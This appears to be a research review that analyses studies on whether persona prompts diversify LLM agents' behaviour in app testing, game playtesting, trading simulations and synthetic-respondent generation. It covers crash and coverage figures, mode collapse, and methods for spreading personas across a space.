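The persona group could be ahead because each agent finds more or because the agents overlap less. The counts allow a rough separation of the two. The average persona triggered 33.3 / 22 = 1.52 times as many crashes as a single no-persona agent. Going from one agent to nine multiplied the no-persona total by 36 / 22 = 1.64, but it multiplied the average persona's total by 132 / 33.3 = 3.96. So

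132 / 36 = (33.3 / 22) × (3.96 / 1.64) ≈ 1.52 × 2.42 ≈ 3.7.

The smaller overlap accounts for more of the lead than the better individual results do. This assumes that 22 crashes is typical of a single no-persona agent, which the study doesn't establish.

The researchers attribute the 17 crashes that only the agent without a persona triggered to that agent's randomness, but a developer would still want to know about them. A tester who ran both groups would have found 149 crashes, which is a reason to include some runs without a persona if there is enough time.

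The counts also suggest that what the personas typed had little effect on the number of crashes, even though invalid text would seem the most likely to break an app. Each strategy occurs once with each input habit, so the averages are easy to compare. Personas that typed invalid text triggered 33.0 crashes on average, those that typed short valid text 33.7, and those that typed long valid text 33.3. Personas that concentrated on clickable elements triggered slightly more crashes (35.3 on average) than those that concentrated on input fields (32.0). On the study's measure of effective text input, however, the click-focused personas scored below the no-persona agent, and the input-focused personas scored nearly eight times as high as that agent.

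The study doesn't break the crashes down by habit, so the habits may still have led to different crashes. But the similar averages suggest that part of each persona's gain came from having any testing style in the prompt. On a general measure of effective actions, the persona agents scored 33% to 47% higher than the no-persona agent. The study would have needed another control, such as a profile of equal length about the tester's job and hobbies, to show how much of the gain depended on the persona's content.

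### Eleven functional bugs

A functional bug leaves the app running but makes it do the wrong thing. Three of the researchers reviewed the recordings and counted a bug only if they all agreed. Adding up the last column of the table for the nine personas gives

3 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 3 = 31,

or 3.4 per persona, compared with three for the agent without one. Five personas only matched the no-persona agent, and Persona D did worse. But the 31 finds included 11 different bugs, among them all three that the no-persona agent had found. Here nearly all of the benefit is in the union. A tester who picked one persona at random would have gained very little, while one who used all nine would have found eight additional bugs.

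This comparison may be less fair than the one for crashes. It is unclear from the study whether the no-persona column pools nine repetitions or contains just one set of five attempts per task. If it pools nine, 11 against three is a direct comparison, but otherwise the personas had nine times as many attempts.

The crash results allow a rough correction for the second case. Nine repetitions raised the number of crashes by a factor of 1.64, and the same factor would raise three functional bugs to about five. A far more generous assumption is that the 11 bugs are all equally easy to find and that each repetition has an independent 3/11 chance of finding each one. Nine repetitions would then find

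11 × [1 − (8/11)⁹] ≈ 10.4

bugs, almost as many as the personas. The small growth in crashes makes this unlikely, because repetitions of the no-persona agent evidently tended to find the same faults. The personas were therefore probably ahead in functional bugs as well, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. The numbers are also small, with all 11 bugs coming from six of the 15 tasks.

### How alike the runs were

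Repeated runs of one persona often scored about 0.9 on PersonaTester's similarity measure. Runs without a persona averaged about 0.45, ranging from 0.31 to 0.7 depending on the task. A persona therefore made the agent much more repetitive, and a tester who runs the same persona five times should expect roughly the same route each time. The agent without a persona behaved erratically, whereas mode collapse would predict that it repeats one routine.

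Across the 15 tasks, runs with different personas had an average similarity of about 0.53, which is, if anything, slightly higher than that of runs without any persona. By this measure, the nine personas did not spread the agents out, although runs with the same persona were tightly grouped.

That is hard to reconcile with the crash counts, where the personas overlapped far less than the repetitions did. The measure doesn't include what the agent types, so it may miss differences that determine whether an app crashes. Alternatively, the no-persona runs may have differed in ways that didn't help find more faults, such as fumbling with different buttons each time.

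The measure is also open to doubt. It uses a BiLSTM, a network that reads a sequence forwards and backwards, to condense each run into a list of numbers. Such a network normally needs training before its output means anything, but the study doesn't describe any, saying only that the researchers chose the configuration with help from GPT and earlier work. If they trained the network to recognise personas, it would rate runs of the same persona as similar partly by design. If they left its weights random, a similarity of 0.53 would have no clear interpretation. They found a similar pattern after replacing the GPT models with DeepSeek models, which makes a quirk of one model family a less likely explanation but doesn't resolve the doubt about the network.

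The crash totals are better evidence because they don't depend on this network. However, they come from carrying out an assigned task in different ways, not from exploring a whole app.

### Seven kinds of player

*MIMIC* (Chen, Habchi and Wei, 2025) gives each game-testing agent one of seven traits that earlier research had identified in players: achievement, adrenaline, aggression, caution, completion, curiosity and efficiency. A planner proposes actions that suit the trait, another module carries them out, and a third summarises the result for the agent's memory.

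The trait also affects which memories the planner sees. For each memory, a model writes a short note on how a player with that trait would feel about the action and its outcome. The program then shows the planner the five memories whose notes best match the trait, along with five from similar situations. An aggressive agent is therefore likely to see memories of fights that an aggressive player would have enjoyed. Another source of variety doesn't depend on the trait. If recent plans contain no new actions or objects, the planner switches between choosing the next move and breaking a larger goal into parts.

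Chen and colleagues tested MIMIC with GPT-4o on two open-source dungeon games. A complete test had seven runs, one per trait, and they repeated it three times. They measured code coverage and interaction coverage. Interaction coverage includes the share of the map that agents visited and the share of possible combinations of action and circumstances that they tried, such as throwing a stone at a door while carrying a potion.

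The smaller game, *Dungeon Adventures*, has just four levels. MIMIC ran 95.7% of its code and tried all 72 combinations. *Shattered Pixel Dungeon* is much larger, with 25 levels, more than 250 types of item and about 11.3 million combinations. These are the results for that game after four hours per run:

| | MIMIC | Without memory and traits | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 30.5% | 30.3% | 60.0% |
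| Branches | 24.5% | 24.5% | 49.6% |
| Combinations | 0.188% | 0.075% | 1.646% |
| Map of the first four levels | 14.4% | 10.7% | 47.1% |

MIMIC and the simpler version ran practically the same amount of code. The differences, 0.21 percentage points for code and 0.04 for branches, are well within the variation between MIMIC's three tests. Chen and colleagues point out that the simpler version is faster, taking about 2,500 actions per run to MIMIC's 1,500. After the same number of actions, MIMIC's code coverage was about two points higher. MIMIC would therefore give slightly better code coverage to a tester limited to a number of actions, but not to one paying for machine time.

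The gain in combinations is much larger, with MIMIC trying 2.5 times as many as the simpler version while taking fewer actions. One would hope for such a difference from varied styles of play, because the same code can handle a stone thrown at a door and a stone thrown at a monster. But the experiment doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because the simpler version lacks both the traits and the memory, and no version lacks only the traits. Chen and colleagues later describe the simpler version as identical to MIMIC except for the personalities, which contradicts their definition of it. Memory alone could plausibly explain the gain, since an agent that remembers what worked may survive longer and collect more items to combine. A third version, with only the planner, tried even fewer combinations than the simpler version (0.022%), so components other than the traits matter.

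They also give no separate coverage figures for the seven traits. The group may have done well because its members complemented one another, or because one or two traits suited the game.

*MIMIC-Py* (Chen, Habchi and Wei, 2026) rebuilds the system as a reusable tool. The traits are now text prompts that a tester can edit, and adapting the tool to the three games took an average of 123 lines of code on the game's side. The paper adds no new agent components and no new evaluation, but the tool should make the missing ablation easier to run. A tester could replace the trait with a neutral prompt and keep the memory, as long as the notes about the player's preferences were also made neutral.

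### More varied play in Minecraft

In the 2025 study's third game, *Minecraft*, Chen and colleagues compared MIMIC with ODYSSEY, another group's language-model agent for the game. Both attempted eight tasks, ranging from making sugar to surviving for a day, on three maps. The entropy of MIMIC's actions, measured both singly and in sequences of up to three, was significantly higher than ODYSSEY's on six of the eight tasks. The exceptions were making sugar and shearing a sheep, which leave little room for different approaches.

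Some of the variety in the agents' behavior matched their traits. When the task was to obtain a diamond, the aggressive agent spent 21.5% of its actions on combat, while the cautious agent avoided combat completely and made torches before it went mining. A tester looking for faults in the combat system would see only the aggressive agent reach it.

The comparison with ODYSSEY is weak evidence about personas in general, because the two systems differ in many other ways. MIMIC ran on GPT-4o and wrote its own code for new actions, while ODYSSEY ran on a small model adapted to the game and chose from 183 functions that people had written in advance. An agent that can invent actions has more to choose from, which can raise its entropy whatever its personality. Chen and colleagues argue that the ability to write code would not have made ODYSSEY's solutions more diverse, but they did not test this.

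Higher entropy is not always a good sign, either. ODYSSEY's actions were more varied than MIMIC's on the two simple tasks, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to ODYSSEY calling unrelated functions when it had none that fitted its plan. For example, it kept mining iron when the plan was to smelt it.

### More page types, but also an instruction to find them

Song and colleagues report that personas widened the coverage of individual agents. On the ten websites they studied, each persona visited 40% to 47% of the known page types in the baseline version of the system and 64% to 70% in the full version. These figures cover five of the 15 personas and a mixed group of additional ones. If the five page types they list as examples (homepage, search results, detail page, reviews and feed) were the complete list, each persona would have gone from visiting about two page types per site to a little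 over three.

The full system differed from the baseline in more than its persona prompts. Its commands also took the agent's history into account, and it explicitly encouraged the agent to explore several page types. Page-type coverage measures that same behavior, so the encouragement alone might have produced the whole increase. In games, designers have raised coverage without personas by rewarding agents for novel actions, according to the survey of automated playtesting in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

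The study also can't show whether the personas covered more as a group, because its method always puts the group's coverage at 100%.

This result differs from PersonaTester's, where a persona made the agent follow a narrower range of routes, but the agents had different instructions. PersonaTester's personas included instructions to specialise, for instance in input fields, while the full system of Song and colleagues included instructions to look around. In both cases the agents roughly followed their instructions. Whether a persona narrows or widens a single agent's exploration may depend mostly on which kind of instruction comes with it.

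### Personas as test instructions

Some of the bugs PersonaTester found have an obvious connection to one line of the persona. In one app, long text covers the "Send" button, and the bug was found by personas A, F and H, the three that type long text. In another, a filter fails only if the tester applies it at the start of a session. Personas A and G found that bug, and they are the only two that are both methodical and focused on clickable elements. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, so they illustrate the idea but don't test a prediction. Still, they show how a group can cover more when its members have different habits, though a plain instruction to type long text would probably have led an agent to the "Send" button bug just as well.

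The division of labour is even clearer in *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing*, where the personas have job titles. Only about 12% of the bugs were found by more than one of the nine personas. The security personas made most of the detections of two common kinds of attack, SQL injection (typing database commands into a form) and cross-site scripting (planting a program in a web page). The accessibility and user-experience personas found most of the problems with navigation, error messages and the labels that screen readers rely on. This division is to be expected, since the personas also contain different goals.

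The 12% overlap needs to be compared with the overlap between repeated runs of one persona. If two runs of the accessibility tester also had few bugs in common, some of the apparent variety between personas would be due to chance. The study also doesn't compare the nine personas with an equal number of runs without a persona.

There is less evidence for personas that describe a kind of player rather than a kind of test. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) presents an agent that reads its personality from a text file. In two runs with personas, it finished the same game by different routes and completed different quest lines. The researchers hope such runs will reveal parts of a game that offer too little to players with a certain style, but they don't claim that the agent imitates real players accurately. With only two runs, the routes could also differ because an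 agent that makes many choices varies from run to run.

Comparing three groups of agents, each with the same number of runs, would separate these explanations. The first group would have PersonaTester's nine personas, the second would have the same testing habits written as plain instructions in the goal, and the third would have nine biographies with no testing habits. If the first two groups found about the same number of faults and the third found no more than repeated runs without a persona, the benefit would come from the instructions. None of these studies ran that comparison. A tester who only wants to find more faults can still use PersonaTester's approach if there is time to run several personas.

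## When do personas fail to add diversity, or reduce it?

PersonaTester's nine personas found more faults as a group, even though repeated runs of any one persona were very similar. Other experiments with personas have gone less well, for different reasons. Agents with different personas may behave alike. A persona may become a rigid script that the agent follows regardless of what happens around it. It may also become a stereotype, where the agent adds traits that nobody specified because it associates them with one that was. A group of agents with rigid scripts can still score as very diverse, so a test for one of these problems can miss another.

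### Different characters, similar answers

*PERSONAWEAVER* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2026) examined whether characters with varied biographies also behave differently. Three models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.5 35B) created characters for ten settings, including a small Texas town and a fantastical city of green towers. Each combination of method and model produced 1,000 characters. Every character responded to ten moral statements, such as "You should not steal things from other people", and ten questions, such as "What do you do for fun?"

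One existing method has the model write the characters directly. Another takes profiles from PersonaHub, a large collection of synthetic personas, and adapts them to the setting. Both produced characters with different jobs and hobbies, but most of the characters agreed with moral statements and answered questions directly.

Qraitem and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask explicitly for characters who "differ meaningfully in their values and conversational tendencies", and included the earlier characters so that the model could avoid repeating them. The new profiles described values and manners more explicitly, but GPT-4o's still centred on compassion, loyalty and duty. The characters' answers stayed close to the models' defaults.

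Assigning the behaviour worked better. PersonaWeaver draws at random from two fixed lists, one of eight moral positions and one of eight ways to react to a question, such as refusing, deflecting or joking. Characters then both agreed and disagreed with the moral statements, and some evaded the questions. One character in the Texas town likes birdwatching. Depending on his assigned reaction, he describes the hobby, declines to answer, jokes about being a wildlife expert, or wonders why people ask such things.

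As expected, the instruction to refuse produced refusals, but models did not always follow their instructions. In a check on two of the settings, GPT-4o and Qwen clearly followed each type of instruction at least 87% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna followed the instruction to deflect in only 31% of its answers, and the instruction to comment on being questioned in 13%.

Some of the agreement that Qraitem and colleagues count as sameness may be realistic, because most people would also agree that stealing is wrong. The study has no human answers for comparison. Their own population may be less realistic, since the system gives refusal and hostility the same weight as a direct answer. They also tested what characters say, not what they do in an environment.

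### What a more detailed profile adds

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether more detailed personas increase diversity. They used 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub, each in a detailed and a short version. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" was shortened to "a PR manager". Two models each answered every prompt as every persona, which makes 10,000 responses per model at each level of detail (the study's figure of 100,000 seems to be a mistake). The models also answered each prompt once without a persona.

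One measure was the compression ratio, the size of a text divided by its compressed size. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.36 | 2.77 |
| Short persona | 2.30 | 2.71 |
| Detailed persona | 2.27 | 2.71 |
| No persona, with a length limit | 2.29 | 2.57 |

Any persona made the wording slightly more varied. Adding detail to the persona lowered DeepSeek's ratio by a further 0.03 but did not lower Llama's. Limiting the length of the answers increased the variety of Llama's wording more than a persona did. Neither kind of persona did better than no persona on a measure meant to capture similarity of meaning.

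These results are about text rather than actions, and the test was indirect even for text. Kambhatla and colleagues calculated each score over answers to 100 different prompts, with a different persona for each. Much of the variety in those answers comes from the prompts, whereas a tester who sends many personas into one app usually gives them all the same goal.

Kambhatla and colleagues also report a result that may be more relevant to agents. When DeepSeek answered the same prompt with a short persona and with a detailed one, the two answers had an average similarity of 0.79. The similarity tended to be higher for longer prompts (a correlation of 0.36), and they conclude that detailed instructions override the persona. The correlation is modest, but an exploring agent's prompt is full of detailed instructions, screen descriptions and records of past actions, which all compete with the persona.

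### A persona in words but not in actions

A persona can also change how a model describes itself while hardly affecting its choices. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared the self-descriptions and choices of 12 models. They wrote an agreeable persona and a self-controlled one from lists of trait words, and had the models fill in standard personality questionnaires and perform a task related to each trait.

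To test agreeableness, the researchers asked the model about a moral dilemma, then presented it again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer to match. To test self-control, they had the model play a card game in which turning over more cards can win more points but risks a penalty.

They then tried to tell from the responses whether the prompt had included the persona. This was easy with the questionnaire responses. In one version of the test, the regression coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness but 0.03 for giving in to the user, which was not significant (p = 0.67). Across three ways of wording the personas, the effect on giving in was weak and inconsistent, and the self-controlled persona had no reliable effect on the card game.

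Bai and colleagues found that a chair's traits had large effects on medical decisions, but they also note that studies find a gap between self-description and behaviour. In another case they cite, a persona made agents in a group stay silent only when the agents also had a history of the discussion.

Part of the gap may come from asking about broad personality traits, which predict specific actions poorly in people too. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), replaced general statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" with statements of intent about the task itself, such as intending to turn over cards carefully in this game. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on three of the four tasks, similar to the figure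 for people. The best broad traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07.

However, a model that can see its earlier answers may simply be sticking to them. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the models' answers were no longer linked to whether they gave in to a user's opinion, though they were still linked to some other behaviour. Adding a persona made the models describe themselves more consistently across conversations, but it did not make their behaviour match those descriptions. A tester who interviews an agent as Maya and hears that she is curious and impatient has therefore learned little about which buttons she will press.

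### One persona, one repeated action

Personas affected behaviour much more strongly in *THEATRON*, the trading simulation by Wang and colleagues. Each of four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) traded Apple and Tesla shares as an overconfident trader, a loss-averse trader and a trader who follows the crowd, with five runs per combination. The persona changed the sequence of actions in all 24 comparisons with the no-persona baseline, and every comparison reached the lowest p-value possible with five runs per group.

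GPT-5.4-mini's results show why this looks like a success. Without a persona, the model chose "hold" on 90% of days with Apple shares and 75% with Tesla shares. As the overconfident trader, it bought or sold on 61% of days with Apple and 75% with Tesla.

The trading personas may have had more effect than the agreeable one because they describe the available actions. The crowd-follower's text, for instance, mentions buying when prices rise and selling when they fall. This explanation would fit the evidence on action words, although the models and tasks also differed.

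But a change in behaviour is not always an increase in variety. With three actions to choose from, action entropy can reach at most log 3, or 1.10. These are the averages for the two shares:

| Model | No persona | Overconfident | Loss-averse | Crowd-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.53 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
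| Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

An overconfident persona nearly doubled the entropy of GPT's trading choices but reduced Gemini's almost to zero. Without a persona, Gemini bought Tesla shares on 24% of days, held on 23% and sold on 53%. With the overconfident persona, it bought every day, whether the price had risen or fallen. All three personas made Gemini's choices less varied. Personas could not have reduced Qwen3-8B's variety much, because it held on more than 90% of days without one.

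Gemini's behaviour doesn't even fit the persona very well. The text describes somebody with "a strong tendency to overtrade". In this simulation a purchase earns the next day's price change and then expires, so buying every day is equivalent to buying once and keeping the share. Every run ended with a return of −9.05%, which is exactly the change in Tesla's price over the period:

ln(346.46 / 379.28) = −0.0905.

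The supposedly restless trader did the same as an investor who never trades again. But Wang and colleagues' check for overconfidence counts the days on which the agent buys or sells, so these runs get a perfect score.

Identical runs can also come from an agent that responds to its situation. In a later five-month period of Apple prices, Gemini as the crowd-follower also produced the same sequence in all five runs, but it switched between actions and followed the direction of the price 95% of the time. Within-persona similarity can't distinguish this agent from the one that always buys. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the action changes when the situation does. In an app, the researcher could show the agent an error message or an unexpected pop-up and see whether it reacts.

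Models given the loss-averse persona followed different scripts. In the later Apple period, Qwen3-8B and GPT chose to hold on more than 90% of days, whereas Qwen3-14B sold on 77%. Both are arguably ways to avoid losses, but Wang and colleagues expected a loss-averse trader to respond to events, holding more often after a loss than after a gain. The persona did not significantly increase this tendency over the baseline for any of the eight combinations of model and share in the original period.

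More prompting didn't reliably solve the problem. Wang and colleagues tried adding a worked example, with a warning not to treat it as a default action, and separately tried asking for step-by-step reasoning, but Gemini's entropy as the overconfident trader stayed at 0.01 or below. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,202 examples of in-character decisions, after which the loss-averse trader held every day. The training data probably caused this, since 813 of its 816 loss-averse labels were "hold".

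GPT's higher entropy also had a drawback. Its five runs with the overconfident persona trading Apple shares ended with returns between −27% and +12%, although the prompts and prices were identical. Wang and colleagues interpret this as switching from day to day without a stable policy. Erratic behaviour may be more useful than a repeated action for finding faults, but it makes it harder to attribute a particular run's findings to the persona.

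### One trait brings others with it

Stereotypes can make a set of personas less varied than their written profiles. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a single trait in a profile and looked for changes in unrelated choices. For example, when they changed a user from risk-seeking to risk-averse, models also changed their choice between a bright orange phone case and a grey one.

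With two options, the measure is the difference between two probabilities:

S = |P(orange | likes risk) − P(orange | avoids risk)|.

If a model picks the orange case 70% of the time for the risk-taker and 50% of the time for the cautious user, S is 0.20. Ren and colleagues counted anything above 0.15 as a shift. They tested five open-weight models on 477 invented decision problems, including some that linked attitudes to time with preferences for sound.

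Some association is to be expected when a profile doesn't mention colour. More surprisingly, the association remained when the profile said that the user had no preference. The unrelated choice still shifted in 38% to 76% of the problems, depending on the model, compared with at most 3.6% when the profile gave a definite preference, such as for muted colours. The models could correctly report that the user had no colour preference, yet the user's attitude to risk still affected their choices.

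Experiments that interfered with the models' internal attention suggest that the unwanted shift occurs because the models attend directly to the risk description while evaluating the options, even when the question is about colour. Blocking this attention reduced the shift by 72% to 88%, but also weakened the effect of risk on decisions where risk mattered.

Personas may add little diversity to exploration if most of their traits follow from one another. Five traits with two values each allow 32 combinations, but if the first trait determines the other four, only two kinds of user remain. A cautious retired pilot might then also be slow, tidy and uninterested in changing the flashcard app's colours, even though some cautious people love bright themes. Ren and colleagues' results suggest specifying a value for every trait that matters. But this can have side effects, since stating a preference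 for muted colours also made some models choose risky options less often.

That study doesn't involve social groups, where stereotypes can do more harm. Kambhatla and colleagues cite five earlier studies as evidence that persona prompts can flatten identities or produce caricatures. Qraitem and colleagues cite Lee and Jeon, who found that models that process images and text wrote more uniform stories about people who looked Black. Taillandier and colleagues point out that Western and English-speaking cultures are overrepresented in training text, so models have less varied material about everyone else. If an agent acting as an older user is always slow and confused, that persona adds one caricature and none of the variety among older people. None of these three teams tested how much these problems affect exploration.

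### Why models favour typical answers

Researchers often attribute the similarity of model outputs to mode collapse. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured their similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river.

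In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the similarity scores lack a proper baseline, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a style even if their ideas differ. When they compared only answers with different ideas, the median similarity was already about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. They also point out that the original study has no human answers to the same requests, and that people have compared time to a river since ancient times.

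Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism makes the effect look smaller, but the effect remains. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time still mentioned a river.

They also tested the persona of a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés, on 12 topics. One measure of spread, which roughly counts the independent directions in which the responses vary, rose from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled responses. The effective number of ideas, calculated like perplexity, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change was not significant. A plain instruction to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose gave a similar number, 3.97. With the persona, the most common idea became less dominant, but the responses also became harder to classify, which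 limits what the count of ideas can show. The persona clearly changed the wording in this test, but it is unclear whether it increased the number of ideas.

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open. One candidate is post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. In a common form of it, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal result of this training is

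π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀(y) is the earlier probability of answer y, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and people like them equally, but the reward model happens to score one of them 0.2 higher. If β is 0.1, that answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. The model now gives it 88% of the time.

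Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. An arbitrary preference could arise in those cases, but they did not train a model to test whether such a preference causes repetition. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that earlier training also contributes to repetition, because it already favours likely continuations.

Han and colleagues used questionnaires to compare six small models before and after post-training, without special personas. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers varied less from run to run. They report this reduction as 40% to 45% in one place and 60% to 66% in another. This is weak evidence about what an agent would do in an app, given the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave.

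### The default assistant

Post-training also gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to consultants and reviewers. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end.

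When asked to play roles close to the default assistant, such as lawyer or researcher, the models typically took on the job but still introduced themselves as an AI. When Lu and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity away from the assistant, the models adopted these roles more fully. Most app users have ordinary jobs, so personas that represent them, such as a nurse or an engineer, may leave much of the assistant's behavior unchanged.

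Lu and colleagues found that models drifted away from the assistant during emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature. This is the opposite direction from the one commonly claimed, in which a model in a role gradually returns to the assistant. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and other well-defined tasks. Exploring an app resembles those tasks, so an agent may well behave like an assistant from the start, whatever its profile, but the study did not test agents with personas in such an environment.

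There is less evidence that agents gradually return to an average persona. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which persona effects weakened over long interactions, and Taillandier and colleagues say that agents may converge on an average persona but that this has yet to be tested directly. A Gemini agent with an overconfident trader persona showed no sign of such a return in 102 days of buying.

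### Profiles written by the same model

If a model writes the personas and then acts them out, its defaults can shape both the profile, through its idea of a typical nurse, for example, and the behaviour, through its idea of what such a nurse would do. Qraitem and colleagues found that models asked to write whole characters tended to produce familiar types, such as a local hairstylist and a jazz musician for a Baltimore neighbourhood.

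PersonaWeaver instead has the model list 30 options for each of ten attributes, such as occupation and appearance, and a program combines them at random. One result was a wealthy yoga instructor who dresses like a biker. Another language model rated how conventional the combinations were from 1 to 5. For characters by GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen, the median was 2 with random combination and 3 or 4 with the other methods. A human rater still found the unusual characters believable, giving them an average plausibility of 4.82 out of 5, compared with at least 4.98 for the others.

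Unusual biographies may still lead to ordinary behaviour. Qraitem and colleagues gave PersonaWeaver's characters both a random background and an assigned way of behaving, and did not test the backgrounds alone. Having a different model write the profiles might not help much either, if models are as similar as Jiang and colleagues report.

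## How can a set of personas be built to reach more behaviours?

A tester building a varied set of personas first has to decide whether it should match a population or cover a range of behaviour. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) calls these aims density matching and support coverage. With density matching, each type of user has the same share of the personas as of the app's real users, while with support coverage, a rare type gets as many personas as a common one.

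### Matching a population or covering a range

Suppose the flashcard app has four types of user and a tester can do only 12 runs. The tester could draw 12 personas at random, in proportion to each type's share of real users, or write three personas for each type.

| Type of user | Share of users | Chance of at least one among 12 random personas | Personas in the even set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies ready-made decks | 80% | almost 100% | 3 |
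| Writes cards | 14% | 84% | 3 |
| Shares decks | 4% | 39% | 3 |
| Exports decks | 2% | 22% | 3 |

The random set contains 2.4 of the four types on average, while the even set always contains all four. The tester would need 149 random personas to have a 95% chance of including at least one exporter.

However, the even set misrepresents how common a problem is. Three of the 12 runs may hit an export screen crash that affects only 2% of users. The tester can correct for this by weighting each run by its type's real share of users, but only if those shares are known. Matching a population also takes more than correct shares. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that synthetic survey respondents meant to stand in for individuals must also reproduce how much similar people differ and how their attitudes correlate.

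An even set is therefore better for finding faults, and a matched set is better for estimating how many people a fault will affect. PersonaTester partly combined the two by keeping only testing styles that were common among human testers and then giving each the same number of runs.

### A program that spreads personas out

Paglieri and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a program that writes a set of personas for any setting. It works in these steps:

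1. The user describes a setting in a few words. A model expands the description, proposes two or three axes on which people could differ, and writes a questionnaire with five-point answers for each axis. For elderly residents of a Japanese village in 2010, the axes were community cohesion, technology adoption and adherence to tradition.
2. The program decides roughly where each persona sits on every axis. It does this for the whole set before it writes any full profile. One version picks the positions with a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points more evenly than ordinary random numbers do.
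3. A model expands each short description into a full persona. These calls run in parallel because the positions are already fixed.
4. Each persona answers the questionnaire, and the program clears its memory after every question. The average answer on each axis turns the persona into a point in a space with two or three dimensions.

The main measure of success is how much of that space lies near a persona. With personas at points z₁, …, z_N and 10,000 random test points x₁, …, x_M,

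coverage = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[minᵢ ‖xⱼ − zᵢ‖ ≤ k].

The bracket equals 1 if the nearest persona is within distance k. Paglieri and colleagues set k so that an evenly spread set of the same size would cover 99% of the space. k shrinks as the set size N grows, so the test is stricter for larger sets.

Five other measures make it harder for a poor set of personas to score well. They are the volume of the smallest convex shape around all the points, the average distance between personas, the smallest distance between any two, the size of the largest empty region, and the divergence from an even spread. For example, a few extreme personas could produce a large volume while leaving the middle empty, but the size of the largest empty region would reveal the gap.

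Paglieri and colleagues then improved the program with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the best versions. Over 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited the prompts and the sampling method. Each new version wrote 25 personas for a batch of questionnaires and received scores on all six measures. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to a smaller model, but it only has to be done once, and anyone can then use the finished program with little compute.

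On ten questionnaires that the search had not used, the best version covered 82% of the space, and four alternatives covered between 44% and 73%. The alternatives were:

- Diversity Prompting, a version of the program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote once with the same aim
- Nemotron Personas, a fixed collection of 100,000 profiles based on US demographic statistics
- the standard generator of Concordia, a simulation library, which writes formative childhood memories
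- a name with no description

The table gives results from further tests. The first column is from a repeat of the coverage test with 100 personas instead of 25. The second shows how much of the spread in 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality questionnaire was covered by 100 personas. The last two show the share of all known problems that 25 personas raised when reacting to a flawed product plan.

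| Method | Coverage, 100 personas | Human Big Five answers | Meal-delivery plan | Relocation plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 59% | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity Prompting | 52% | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron Personas | 31% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia generator | 42% | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 23% | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The evolved program was designed to cover a range, but on the Big Five its personas also matched the human distribution more closely than profiles based on real demographics did, which complicates the choice between the two aims. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to mode collapse. If a model's default characters are all similar and agreeable, spreading them out also brings them closer to a real population. Of the personas, 98% stayed within the range of human answers, so the program did not gain coverage by inventing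 unrealistic people.

The improvement seems to come more from asking a strong model for variety than from the long search. The evolved program's lead over Diversity Prompting was within the margin of error for the meal plan and about 1.9 standard errors for the relocation plan. With 100 personas, the Diversity Prompting set was also closer to an even spread.

### Answers are not actions

These experiments scored answers to questions, not actions in an environment. The personas in the product tests only wrote reactions, and none had to navigate an app. Some of those reactions would help a designer, such as the point that people who share a flat may not have fridge space for a week of meals.

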